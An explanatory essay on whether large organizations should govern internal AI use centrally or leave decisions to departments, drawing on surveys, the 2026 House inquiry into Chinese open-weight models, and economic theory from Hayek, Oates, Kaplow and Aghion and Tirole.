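# Centralized versus departmental governance of AI use inside large organizations

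## What internal AI use is and who can decide about it

Internal AI use is the use of AI by an organization's own staff and systems to do its work, whether the organization buys the AI or builds it. Examples include a nurse having a chatbot summarize a patient's chart and a bank screening its own suppliers with a machine-learning model. Large organizations have three broad options for who makes and applies the rules. A central office, such as a chief AI officer or a governance board with authority over the whole organization's AI use, can decide everything. Each department can decide for itself, where a department is any unit below the center with its own managers and work, such as a faculty, a hospital or a subsidiary. Or the central office can set a minimum standard, which every department must meet and may exceed, and leave the rest to the departments. Outside law also limits what an organization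 may do with its AI, but how governments regulate the companies that develop AI models is a separate subject.

The question of who can decide about AI use arises because many departments now use it. In May and June 2026, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Nearly nine in ten said their organizations regularly use AI in at least one business function, and 56% said they use it in three or more, up from 51% a year earlier.

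Suppose a university runs a hospital, and three of its departments want to use the same AI assistant under the same contract. Their uses carry very different risks. The hospital wants it to draft discharge summaries from patient records, and a summary that leaves out a drug allergy can injure a patient. The personnel office wants it to rank job applicants, and a ranking that marks down older applicants can bring a discrimination claim against the whole university. A laboratory that designs infrared sensors wants it to search unpublished design notes. Those notes may contain technology that US law forbids some foreigners to see without a license, so using the assistant could result in an illegal export if the vendor stores the notes abroad.

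Some staff are also better placed than others to notice a problem. A doctor who knows the patient will probably catch the missing allergy. A recruiter may never see the age bias, because it shows only across thousands of applications, and a postdoc may not know that the notes fall under export law.

Each of these is a separate use case, meaning one AI system applied to one task in one setting. Reviewers usually assess use cases individually, because a general review of "the assistant" would leave most questions about using it to rank applicants unanswered. But some facts concern the product itself, such as where the vendor stores data and whether it trains models on that data. If three departments each investigate these facts, they duplicate the work and may reach different answers.

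Campus Technology's *Why AI Strategy Belongs in the President's Office* (2026) describes a composite campus where one department has an advising chatbot, another has a productivity tool that the IT office discovered only after somebody had signed the contract, and a third has an AI policy that bears little relation to what its teachers do. The productivity tool is an example of shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work that the organization has not approved or does not know about. The article argues for central control, but it relies on a survey by Educause, the association for technology in higher education, in which 57% of institutions called AI a strategic priority and 22% had an institution-wide strategy.

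### The decisions that "governance" lumps together

Governing AI involves at least six separate decisions, and the university has to settle who makes each one.

| Decision | What somebody has to settle | In the university's case |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | What use cases of a given kind must satisfy | No patient record goes to a vendor that trains models on it |
| Sorting by risk (triage) | Which rules and which reviewer apply to a use case | Ranking applicants is high-risk; drafting job advertisements is not |
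| Approving | Whether the use case may start | The hospital may use the assistant for summaries that a doctor signs |
| Granting a waiver | Whether one case may go ahead, on the record, without meeting a minimum standard | The laboratory may skip the usual logging for three months, because the logs would copy restricted notes |
| Monitoring | Whether the use case still works as the reviewer expected | A clinician compares a sample of summaries with the charts every month |
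| Stopping | Whether to suspend or end the use | The personnel office turns the ranking off after a complaint |

Any of the six decisions can sit with the central office or with a department. The center might write the rule on patient records and decide all waivers, while the hospital sorts, approves and monitors its own uses. Even if each decision sat wholly at one level, there would be 64 possible arrangements, of which only one is purely central and one purely departmental. In practice a single decision may also be split, as when a central board approves only high-risk cases. "Centralized" and "departmental" are therefore the ends of a range. Delegated judgment, in which a department decides for itself within any limits the center has set, lies between them. A 2025 White House memorandum on AI in US federal agencies splits the decisions in roughly this way.

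Whoever triages the use cases also chooses the reviewer. If the personnel office may label its ranking tool "administrative support", a central board with exclusive power over high-risk cases will never see it. But the accounting and consulting firm PwC (2025) warned in its survey of 310 US business leaders that committees can become a bottleneck if they must review every AI system. Control over waivers is just as sensitive, because a minimum standard that a department can waive for itself is closer to advice than to a requirement.

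Several people can hold the power to stop an AI use case without getting in each other's way, whereas requiring two offices to approve one lengthens the wait. Letting either of two offices switch it off makes the organization safer, though it also leads to some false alarms. Many organizations seem not to have settled how they would stop an AI system. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in such jobs, and 56% did not know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident. KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find* (2026) reports that 39% in the same poll did not know whether a documented process for shutting AI down existed.

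Two common terms describe the middle of the range. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, a central office, the hub, writes the rules and keeps the specialists, while a designated person or small team in each department, a spoke, applies the rules and reports back. In a federated arrangement, departments keep authority over their own AI use and agree on common rules through a joint body, usually a council with a member from every department. The hub gives the spokes their authority and can take it back, whereas a federated council has only the authority that the departments have given it. Practitioners use both terms loosely, and "hybrid" even more loosely, so the label on an organization chart is a poor guide to who makes which of the six decisions.

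### Who holds responsibility now

Survey results on who is responsible for AI governance vary a good deal with the question and the sponsor. The best recent figures on day-to-day responsibility are in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from a survey run jointly with McKinsey. Information security had primary responsibility for AI governance at 21% of organizations, risk and compliance at 19%, and AI-specific roles at 17%, up from 14% a year earlier. Another 5% had no responsible function, down from 9%. McKinsey surveyed about 500 organizations between December 2025 and January 2026, according to its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). The sample had no respondents from China.

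Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, found a different order among some 670 respondents in spring 2024: privacy 22%, legal and compliance 22%, IT 17%, and security 5%. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, published the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so privacy staff are probably overrepresented. Part of the difference from McKinsey's results comes from labeling, since McKinsey's "information security" category includes privacy. AdExchanger, an advertising trade outlet, credits the IAPP with a much higher figure, saying that privacy holds primary responsibility at 67% of companies. That looks like a misreading, because in the report 67% is the share of respondents who felt confident of complying with the EU's AI Act where the privacy function was in charge.

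In the ISACA poll, 28% of respondents said the board or executives would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm or serious error, 18% named the chief information or technology officer, and 13% named the chief information security officer. One in five did not know.

Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) reports that the chief information officer or head of IT makes AI purchasing decisions at 42% of organizations, and the chief executive at 10%. Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026), based on interviews with 306 senior leaders, reports that the chief executive makes the final decision on major AI investments at 40%. Both could be right if chief executives decide the large purchases and IT heads the ordinary ones. Schellman, an audit firm with an interest in selling outside checks, also points out that at most of these organizations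 the executive who approves a tool answers for its failures, which gives that executive a reason to rate its risk as low, whatever the exact numbers.

Few surveys directly cover central and departmental control. McKinsey's *The state of AI*, published in March 2025, came closest. IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows* reports that the survey had 1,491 participants in 101 nations. McKinsey found that organizations often fully centralized risk, compliance and data governance, but most often partly centralized technical staff and the adoption of AI tools. One would expect this pattern if organizations assign each of the six decisions separately. On average, respondents named two leaders in charge of AI governance.

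It is unclear how many organizations have a central AI team. In a June 2026 survey of 573 professionals by the news site VentureBeat, reported by Enterprise DNA (2026), 38% had a central team governing AI across the business. *Companies Are Decentralizing AI*, a field report from the executive network Board.org, found a centralized AI function at only 12% of organizations, shared ownership at 41% and no clear definition at 18%. Some of the gap could arise because an "AI function" may well mean a unit that builds and runs AI, not just a team that governs it. There may also be a regional difference. The recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles observes in its *2025 Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Analytics Officers Artificial Intelligence Report* (2026) that US companies favor hybrids and European ones lean toward control by business units.

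Public disclosures show less than the surveys do. *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), a Thomson Reuters Foundation project with UNESCO, used a language model to read the published documents of 2,972 companies and invited the companies to correct the results. About 40% reported oversight of AI by a board or committee and 31% reported a team or other resource for AI governance, but only 2.7% reported a formal register of their AI models. These shares count only companies with explicit evidence. The researchers coded incomplete or ambiguous disclosures as "insufficient information", not as evidence that a practice was absent, so the true shares may well be higher. Still, a central office without a register would struggle to monitor or stop AI systems, because it would not know which ones were running.

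None of these figures shows which arrangement works best. McKinsey found that organizations with clear ownership of responsible AI, particularly through AI-specific roles or internal audit and ethics teams, averaged 2.6 on its four-level maturity scale, against 1.8 for those with no accountable function. This correlation in survey answers favors having an owner, wherever in the organization that owner sits. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) compares chief AI officers, expanded executive roles, federated councils and ownership by business units, and reports little evidence that any one of them consistently does better. BSI is the British standards body and also sells AI governance training.

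### Three older systems of internal review

There is little evidence on AI governance itself, but organizations have faced the same choice for decades in research ethics review, export-control compliance and privacy compliance. In each, internal reviewers apply outside law to work that departments know better than they do. An AI governance board looking at discharge summaries is in the same position. The comparison is limited, however, because the United States had no single binding federal AI law when the Thomson Reuters Foundation surveyed the rules in April 2026, and the EU was still phasing in its AI Act. A central AI office therefore often enforces rules that the organization wrote itself, which a department head can dispute far more easily than a federal regulation.

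In the United States, the federal government writes the rules for research on human subjects, and a committee inside the institution, called an institutional review board (IRB), makes most of the other decisions. The board must approve a study before it starts if a federal agency funds it or if it tests a drug or medical device, though some low-risk studies are exempt. The researcher writes a protocol that sets out what will happen to the participants. The board checks that the risks are no greater than necessary and are reasonable against the expected benefits, that participants are chosen fairly, and that they will give informed consent. It has at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. One experienced member can approve many minimal-risk studies alone, while the full board reviews the riskier ones. The board can waive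 consent under conditions listed in the regulations, and it can suspend a study it has approved. University officials may block a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has rejected.

Export-control law restricts the transfer of weapons, and of goods, software and technical knowledge with military uses, to foreign countries and people. It can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If a US laboratory shows controlled technology to a foreign national who is not a permanent resident, the law generally treats that as an export to the person's home country, though it exempts much research meant for open publication. An export-control officer identifies an item's legal category, checks customers and collaborators against government lists, and judges whether a transfer needs a license. If it does, the officer applies for one, and the government decides whether to grant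 it. The officer's main work is therefore sorting cases, and the officer relies on engineers to do it because an item's category can depend on technical details such as a sensor's resolution.

EU privacy law requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, limits that use to stated purposes, and requires a written impact assessment before any use likely to put people's rights at high risk. Departments usually supply the facts for these assessments, since they know what data they hold and why. The data protection officer (DPO) is the independent privacy adviser and monitor that the law requires in public bodies and in organizations whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data. A DPO reports to the highest level of management, takes no instructions on how to do the job, and is legally protected from being dismissed for doing it. Some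 companies have added AI to the role. The Thomson Reuters Foundation found that among companies that publicly disclosed an AI governance team or resource, 11% named the DPO, the most common answer. But the law gives a DPO no power of approval. A DPO who thinks the personnel office's ranking tool is unlawful can tell the university's leadership and consult the regulator, but management decides whether to switch it off.

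## The case for deciding centrally

Most advocates of deciding centrally are central compliance officers, regulators who want one person to hold accountable, or management consultants. *Why Your Organization Needs an AI Hub* (Martin, Ebeling and colleagues, 2026), published by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in August, presents a full version of the argument. It proposes a single hub that coordinates all of a company's AI work. The hub can have ten full-time staff or more than a hundred, but it needs "explicit authority to oversee all of the company's AI efforts". BCG sells advice on reorganizing companies, so it gains when a company decides it needs a hub. Bain, a rival consultancy with the same commercial interest, wants the chief executive to be personally responsible for AI risk.

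### Errors that other people pay for

A department often pays only part of the cost of its mistakes. Suppose the university's personnel office expects its ranking tool to save $100,000 a year, but each year there is a 2% chance that the tool leads to a discrimination claim costing the university $10 million. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, so the university is better off without the tool. But if the office would pay only a tenth of a claim from its own budget, it expects to lose $20,000 a year and save $100,000, so its manager could approve the tool after an honest and careful calculation. The same thing happens outside AI. When the aerospace group RTX settled export-control charges in 2024, the company as a whole paid.

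Billing the office for the whole claim would be a poor fix for rare, large losses, because the office could never pay $10 million and the manager who chose the tool may have left before the claim arrives. Central review addresses the problem more directly, since the reviewer can count the full $200,000. This argument applies only to decisions that can harm the university beyond the department making them. The center has little reason to get involved when a department uses AI to plan its own seminar timetable, because the department itself suffers if the timetable is bad. A central reviewer may also be too cautious, because the university will blame the reviewer for a claim but will hardly notice $100,000 that the personnel office never saved.

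### Scarce experts, shared contracts

A proper review needs people who understand security, contracts and AI testing, and few departments can employ all of them. In the early phase of BCG's plan, the hub therefore supplies nearly all the AI talent, while business units set the priorities and contribute their knowledge of the work. BCG's example is a medical technology company that started a hub with about 15 full-time staff and halved the time to market for new use cases. BCG does not name the company or compare it with one that left the work to its units. The figure also measures speed, which is weak evidence of whether the hub caught more errors.

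Reviewing an AI product also involves some work that is the same for every department. Bain's rule of thumb is that building an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some autonomy, accounts for about 20% of the work, evaluating it 60% and monitoring it 20%. If that is even roughly right, departments that separately evaluate the same product are duplicating effort in the largest part of the work. They can share the work on the product itself, such as finding out where the vendor stores data, but they still need separate tests for different uses. Testing whether an assistant omits allergies from discharge summaries doesn't help in judging how it ranks job applicants.

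Departments can share a contract too. A negotiator who speaks for the whole university has a better chance than a laboratory buying ten licenses of getting the vendor to accept audits or keep data in the country. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, the US Congress directed the Pentagon's chief digital officer to build one department-wide framework for assessing and buying AI. But if the one security check misses a flaw, every department gets it. Departments that chose different products would spread that risk but have more products to check.

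### When it is cheaper to write a rule once

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow analyzes the economics of a closely related choice. He distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers fix before people act, from standards, whose content somebody settles afterwards, case by case. "No patient record goes to a vendor that trains models on it" is a rule, while "Take appropriate care with patient records" is a standard. (A central minimum standard for AI governance can be either.) Rules usually take more work to write, because somebody has to find the right answer in advance. Standards usually take more work to use, because staff have to decide what the standard requires before acting, and a reviewer has to do so again when judging what they did.

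Rules therefore pay off when the same question keeps coming up. Let *W* be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard, and *d* the effort the rule saves in each case. Over *n* cases, the rule is cheaper if

*n* × *d* > *W*.

Suppose a university rule on patient records takes 180 more hours to write than a vague instruction would, and saves 12 hours of deliberation per use case. It takes 15 cases to recover the extra time. If ten departments have five such cases each, none of them should write the rule for itself, because it would save only 60 hours. A single rule for the whole university would cover all 50 cases and save 600 hours for the same 180 hours of extra work.

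Rules also forbid some harmless uses and allow some harmful ones, which Kaplow discusses as over- and underinclusiveness. If these errors do harm equivalent to *m* hours per case on average, the rule saves only *d* − *m*. With *m* at 6 hours, the break-even point doubles to 30 cases, and with *m* at 12 the rule never breaks even. The center can reduce the errors by adding detail, but that raises *W*. It also has to spend much of *W* again whenever a new kind of AI product makes the rule obsolete, so for AI the 15 cases may have to arrive within a year or so.

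Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply when they can easily find out what a rule requires of them. This seems especially important for shadow AI. A nurse can follow the rule about patient records without asking anybody, but one who has to ask a lawyer what "appropriate care" means may just paste the record into the AI tool.

The calculation supports having the center write rules for questions that many departments share, but it does not show that the center should approve individual use cases. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when someone settles the content of a law, and a central board that judges every case on its merits is applying a standard. This approach has all the drawbacks of a standard, and departments must also wait for the board's decisions.

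### Many small uses

Some risks are visible only to someone who can see how several departments use AI. Suppose one university office sends an AI vendor its travel claims, another its room bookings and a third its staff directory. Each office may reasonably regard its own data as harmless, but together the files could show where a researcher on a restricted defense project is likely to be on a given day.

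Dependence on a single supplier and spending both build up in the same way. Even an organization that counts its AI uses can miss the small ones. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told congressional investigators which Chinese AI models it had put to "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That cutoff is sensible for a single model, but a hundred uses at $4,000 each would cost $400,000 and none would be listed.

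Bain argues that a company that can't inventory its AI can't govern it. That is right, but an inventory doesn't require central approval, because departments could report every use to a central register and still make every decision themselves. Supporters of central approval can answer that busy departments won't keep a register up to date unless they need an entry before they can start. This is plausible, and it would justify making registration compulsory, but it would not justify letting the center decide each case.

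### A department downloads a model

Open-weight models show how these problems combine. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and if the developer publishes them, anybody with suitable computers can download and run the model. The university's sensor laboratory might well want one and consider it the cautious option, because it could search its restricted design notes on its own machines without sending them to any vendor, domestic or foreign.

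But a free download involves no purchase, so the contracts office never hears about it. A postdoc adapts the model, renames it and passes it to an engineering group, which builds it into software for a federal agency. The hospital takes a copy too. Two years later, the government bars that developer's models from federal contract work. The university now has to find every copy under every name, replace the ones in federal projects and explain itself to the agency. The laboratory that first chose the model does almost none of this work.

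On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees raised a version of this problem in a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an inquiry into where the models come from and how companies acquire them. In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion program to remove. They consider the models harder to trace than the equipment, because companies can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

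The chairs used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as case studies. Anysphere had built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Anysphere's model is a product for sale, while DoorDash's case concerns internal AI use. In July, one of DoorDash's founders announced that the company had added Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to its internal code review and got better results than with American models alone, according to *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. DoorDash told the committees that it had authorized and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though DoorDash could move most other uses to different models almost immediately.

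Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and creating an "AI bill of materials", in effect a list of the AI components in a product. If Congress adopts the ban, one team that downloads a Chinese model could put the whole company's federal business at risk.

Licenses can cause trouble as well. Moonshot's license for its newer model, Kimi K3, has special terms if "the Licensee or any of its affiliates" sells access to AI models as a service (quoted in Willison, 2026). Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to use K3 commercially once its revenue passes $20 million over 12 consecutive months, according to *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. The threshold counts the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates,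 however little of it comes from Kimi (Huxiu, 2026). Purely internal use is exempt. A subsidiary can therefore use K3 for its own code review, but if it starts selling access to the model, it can't tell from its own accounts whether it needs Moonshot's permission. Terms also change between versions. The developer MiniMax barred commercial use of its M2.7 model altogether, then allowed it for M3 below a revenue threshold.

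The episode makes a strong case for a central record of which models are running where, but it is weaker evidence that a central office would have chosen different ones. DoorDash described its 25 model families as authorized, so somebody had approved them. A central office attracted by the price might have approved them too, perhaps for everyone. The House report is a political document that favors American alternatives to Chinese models, and there is so far no evidence that hidden backdoors in these models are widespread. Bot Mutiny, which read about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, found no allegation there that the three companies broke any law.

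Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". This extends the argument about errors that harm other people from departments to whole companies, whose errors can harm the country. If Montgomery is right, a central office will not protect the public from the company, even though it will protect the company from its departments.

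### Who answers to outsiders

Congress, courts and regulators generally deal with the organization as a whole and rarely care which department made a decision. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the committee chairs wrote to the chief executives of Airbnb and Anysphere in April to ask how the companies had picked their models. On July 31 the chairs wrote to DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). They gave DoorDash two weeks to list every Chinese model it used and every security test it had run on them. They also asked for a briefing from the staff in charge of AI infrastructure, software security, model evaluation, procurement and legal or compliance review. A company whose departments keep separate records, or none, would struggle to meet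 that deadline.

Some regulators go further and require companies to name who is accountable. Since 2016, for example, British regulators have required banks to identify the senior managers responsible for particular areas of the business. Bain similarly argues that a compliance function cannot settle who is accountable when an AI agent causes harm, so a named individual at the top must be ready to take responsibility for the outcome. Many chief executives seem to have accepted this already. In a BCG analysis, 73% said they have the final say on AI decisions, about twice the share of a year earlier.

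People can answer for decisions they don't make themselves, as chief executives answer for the company's accounts without approving each invoice. But few people will accept blame for AI systems they can't see or switch off, so this argument supports giving the center an up-to-date inventory of AI uses and the power to stop them.

### Does the center know enough?

The weakest premise in the case for deciding centrally is that the central office knows enough to decide well. A reviewer at university headquarters may fully understand an AI assistant's security but not know which omissions from a discharge summary are dangerous on a particular ward.

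The consultancies BCG and Bain reply that the center can ask departments for the local knowledge it lacks. BCG would have business units contribute their expertise from the beginning. Bain calls employees outside technical roles who experiment with AI a company's "sensing network", and recommends structured ways of passing what they learn to the people accountable at the center. Supporters can also point out that many central decisions need little local knowledge, because they depend on things like the terms of a license or where a vendor keeps its data.

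The last point is persuasive for rules about products and contracts, but asking departments for the facts is a weaker remedy when approving individual uses. The department usually wants approval, and it may not know which facts matter to the reviewer. Consultation also takes time, and the delay grows with the number of cases. BCG, the best-known consultancy arguing for a hub, itself warns that a company that waits too long to hand over ownership creates "a central bottleneck". In the third phase of its plan, once business units have the necessary staff and controls, they own and deliver their AI use cases while the hub monitors and governs.

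## The case for leaving decisions to departments

Some large companies choose not to have a central office for AI. Constellation Software, a Canadian group, owns hundreds of small software businesses, many with only a few dozen staff. "There's no CIO [chief information officer] who decides what AI platform we use," its president, Mark Miller, told shareholders in May 2026, according to The Compounding Tortoise's *Constellation Software's 2026 AGM* (2026). Miller's view is that the people running each business should decide because they listen to its customers and build its products. Constellation is an easy case, though, because its businesses sell software to libraries, spas, farms and car dealers, and probably have fewer AI questions in common than the wards of a hospital do.

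Other critics object mainly to waiting for approval. The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng asks how engineers can discover what customers want if they need "sign-off from 5 vice presidents" before running an experiment (Ng, *How Large Companies Can Move Fast in AI*, 2025). University faculty could also argue that judging AI output requires knowledge of the discipline. Historians care whether the summary of a letter keeps its ambiguities, while chemists want the temperature and yield to be right, and a central office is unlikely to know either discipline well enough to judge whether a summary is good enough.

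Economists developed the theory behind these complaints long before AI tools existed. Their arguments all hold only under certain conditions, and much of the dispute is about whether AI use meets them.

### What a form leaves out

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning of whole economies. He distinguished scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. A central authority has to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that may matter to the decision. Hayek concluded that the decision should go to the "man on the spot".

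An AI approval form can hide differences in how departments use the same tool. Suppose two clinics apply to use a summarizing tool and both truthfully tick the box for "human review", so the central reviewer sees identical applications. In one clinic, the doctor who saw the patient signs each summary the same afternoon, while in the other, a temporary doctor signs thirty summaries at the end of a shift.

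Hayek's argument has conditions, and AI use meets only some of them. He thought local knowledge matters most when circumstances keep changing, as they do with AI tools and the work people do with them. But he conceded that chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, and the knowledge needed to test a product's security is closer to that kind. He also said that the man on the spot needs some information about the wider economy, which market prices supply. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise uses less of it without knowing why it is scarce. A personnel office has no price from which to learn what its ranking tool's legal risk costs the rest of the university, so it may use its local knowledge well and still decide badly.

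Hayek also allowed that a decision can draw on a person's knowledge if it is made with that person's "active coöperation". A central office could therefore make the decision if the department took a real part in it.

### One tool in three departments

Suppose the university buys one text-summarizing tool for its legal department, a clinic and its marketing team.

| | Legal department | Clinic | Marketing team |
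|---|---|---|---|
| Text to summarize | Supplier contracts | Notes from earlier visits | 4,000 comments from a student survey |
| Serious error | Omits an exception to the supplier's liability | Lists a drug the patient no longer takes | Makes a rare complaint sound common |
| Useful check | A lawyer reads the clauses behind each point | The doctor goes through the drug list with the patient | Somebody counts the complaints in a sample of 100 comments |
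| Stakes | A loss the university cannot recover | An injured patient | A badly aimed campaign |

A central office might reasonably require someone to check every summary against the full source text. In marketing, that would mean reading all 4,000 comments, which removes the reason for having the tool. In the clinic, the same check could miss a serious error. If a patient stopped taking a drug last week and the notes still list it, the summary will match the notes, so the doctor has to ask the patient.

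In *Centralized v. Decentralized AI Governance*, codemeetscreed, a marketing leader at the software company Sequel.io, similarly argues that the person who analyzes competitors every Monday morning should build the tool for that work, because they know which steps waste time and which need a human. But codemeetscreed wants security and shared data under central control, because most marketing teams have little expertise in either.

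### When one level suits nobody

In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates set out the decentralization theorem, which concerns services that governments provide. Suppose a service affects only the people of one district, and a given level of it costs the same whether the national or the local government provides it. Then giving each district its own efficient level is always at least as good as giving every district the same level, because a district can still choose the uniform level if that is best.

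Suppose the right amount of checking each week is 20 hours in the legal department, 30 in the clinic and 1 in marketing, and each hour above or below that amount costs the organization $100. The best uniform requirement is 20 hours, which is 10 too few for the clinic and 19 too many for marketing, and so costs $2,900 a week. The departments would avoid that loss if each chose the right amount for itself. But if doing the checks centrally saved $4,000 a week, the uniform requirement would be better.

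The two conditions, no effects on outsiders and no savings from scale, hold reasonably well for marketing's choice of how many comments to sample. They fail for vendor checks, which the university needs to do only once, and for any error that brings a claim against the whole university. The clinic is the hardest case because its staff have the most local knowledge, but patients and the university bear most of the harm if staff use AI badly.

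Critics object that the theorem compares local choice only with a uniform central level, and that a center that could set 20, 30 and 1 would do just as well. Oates answered that a central agency is unlikely to know local needs and costs, so the theorem depends on something like Hayek's argument. In *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, Oates (2002) also denied that the real issue is a simple choice between centralization and decentralization.

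### Who has a reason to find out?

Hayek and Oates assume that local people know their own circumstances. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, ask why anyone would make the effort to learn about them. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with too many decisions to make approves proposals without understanding them, which gives the subordinate real authority. A central AI board with hundreds of cases may already be in this position.

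In their model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. Let *E* be the chance that the central office becomes well informed, and *b* the benefit to a department of its own favorite option. If the center's favorite goes ahead instead, the department gets only a fraction *β* of that benefit. What the department gains by becoming informed is then

(1 − *E*) × *b* if the center decides, and (1 − *βE*) × *b* if the department decides.

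Suppose the clinic's favorite way of using the tool would save it 100 hours a month, the center has a 60% chance of being well informed, and *β* is one half. If the center decides, the clinic's research matters only in the 40% of cases where the center is uninformed, so it is worth 40 hours on average. If the clinic decides without doing research, it can follow the center's advice, which saves 30 hours on average (60% × ½ × 100). Doing the research raises the saving to 100 hours, a gain of 70. The clinic therefore has more reason to investigate when nobody can overrule it.

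The model also gives reason to doubt the consultancies' suggestion that a center can simply ask departments for what it doesn't know. When the center decides, a department whose interests differ enough from the center's does better to keep quiet, because a well-informed center is more likely to overrule it. But a department that makes the decision itself can only gain if the center is better informed.

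Aghion and Tirole favor keeping authority at the center when a division's choices hurt other divisions or when the center already understands the question well. Closer supervision, which otherwise tends to weaken initiative, improves behavior when everybody knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement. Sending patient records to a forbidden vendor is a wrong of that kind, but deciding which omissions are dangerous on a particular ward takes investigation. They also describe an intermediate arrangement that preserves some initiative, in which the subordinate can start a project without approval and the superior can stop it later, at some loss.

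The model assumes that a single investigation reveals everything about every option. This assumption matters a good deal for AI because a real department might carefully test whether a tool saves time but never check whom it harms.

### Speed, ownership and many trials

SQLAuthority's *Everyone Expected AI to Come From the Big Companies* uses simple arithmetic to show how required approvals block ideas. If eight people must all agree, and each approves a safe idea 95% of the time, the idea passes 66% of the time. A bold idea that each approves 70% of the time passes only 6% of the time. The calculation assumes the eight opinions are independent, and some bold ideas should be rejected. The argument also applies to long chains of vetoes anywhere in an organization, so a single central reviewer would be faster than a department with five committees.

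A single central reviewer can have a long queue. tianpan.co's *The Federated AI Team* claims that a central AI team can handle two or three projects well, slows down at eight, and at fifteen has a queue so long that some teams go ahead without it. The post gives no data for these numbers, and it describes teams that build AI rather than review it. But reviewers should develop the same backlog, and departments that went ahead without them would be using AI without approval, known as shadow AI.

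Ng's remedy is a "sandbox", a set of limits within which teams need no permission. For example, a team might be allowed to test a product only on employees and on outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements, using no sensitive data and a fixed computing budget. The company pays for thorough security work only once a prototype looks promising. A sandbox would suit the marketing team, provided the survey comments are anonymous, but it would do little for the clinic, which cannot learn much about its summaries without real patient notes.

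Letting departments choose their own AI tools also makes managers responsible for the results. A manager who chose a tool cannot blame head office when it fails, and so has a reason to keep monitoring it. Constellation combines this freedom with measurement. "You need to be measured if we're going to trust you," Miller said at the shareholders' meeting. But the company's bonuses depend on growth and return on capital, and a wasteful AI project will show up in those figures long before an undiscovered privacy breach does.

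Departments that choose separately also try more things. If each of eight departments has a 20% chance of finding a good way to use a tool, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. But if each trial also has a 5% chance of leaking data, the chance of at least one leak is 34%, which is why Ng's limits on harm are important to the argument.

The other departments benefit only if they hear about the success and can recognize it as one. On a September 2025 call about AI, Mark Leonard, Constellation's founder and then president, admitted that "radical decentralization" leads its businesses to duplicate one another's work. He considered the duplication modest and added that "sometimes there are lessons in that", according to the transcript in Solvetheriddle's *Enterprise software and AI part CSU weighs in*. BNN Bloomberg's *Constellation Software unsure if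 AI is a renaissance or recession for programming* (2025) reports that on the same call he urged listeners to test AI against the alternative. Yet Constellation had no common measure of AI progress at the time. Some of its operating groups tracked detailed figures and others collected case studies, which makes it hard to say whose approach worked.

Sharing seems to have increased since then. In March 2026 Miller said he had seen more collaboration on AI across the group in the past year than on any topic in recent memory (MarketBeat, 2026). One of the group's companies, Click Dimensions, built a customer support agent in about four weeks with help from the others. Its general manager says the agent resolved 82% of the simplest requests customers brought to it, but gives no figure for the old system.

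The drug and device maker Johnson & Johnson made specific departments responsible for AI projects after about a year of broad experiments, according to *AI Insights from Big Pharma*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. A central board had overseen as many as 900 experiments, and 10% to 15% of the use cases produced about 80% of the value. These results are good evidence for trying many things, but they also show that a central board can oversee varied experiments. The departments may not have gained the power to approve projects. Jim Swanson, the company's chief information officer, said in the interview *Gen AI Present and Future* that security and architecture experts helped review every proposed generative AI use, though the interview is undated and may predate the change.

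Some evidence also suggests that scattered experiments produce low returns. Codemeetscreed cites a 2025 BCG survey of 300 Nordic executives in which decentralized or federated companies got roughly half the return on AI that centralized ones did. That is only a correlation, but Ng, who does not favor committees, heard something similar from chief executives at Davos. He writes in *From AI Experiments to AI Products* that many small bottom-up projects had failed to produce large gains. His example is a bank that uses AI to cut a loan's preliminary approval from an hour to ten minutes. The bank gains little until it also changes its marketing, application and final review to offer a ten-minute loan, and no single department controls all of those.

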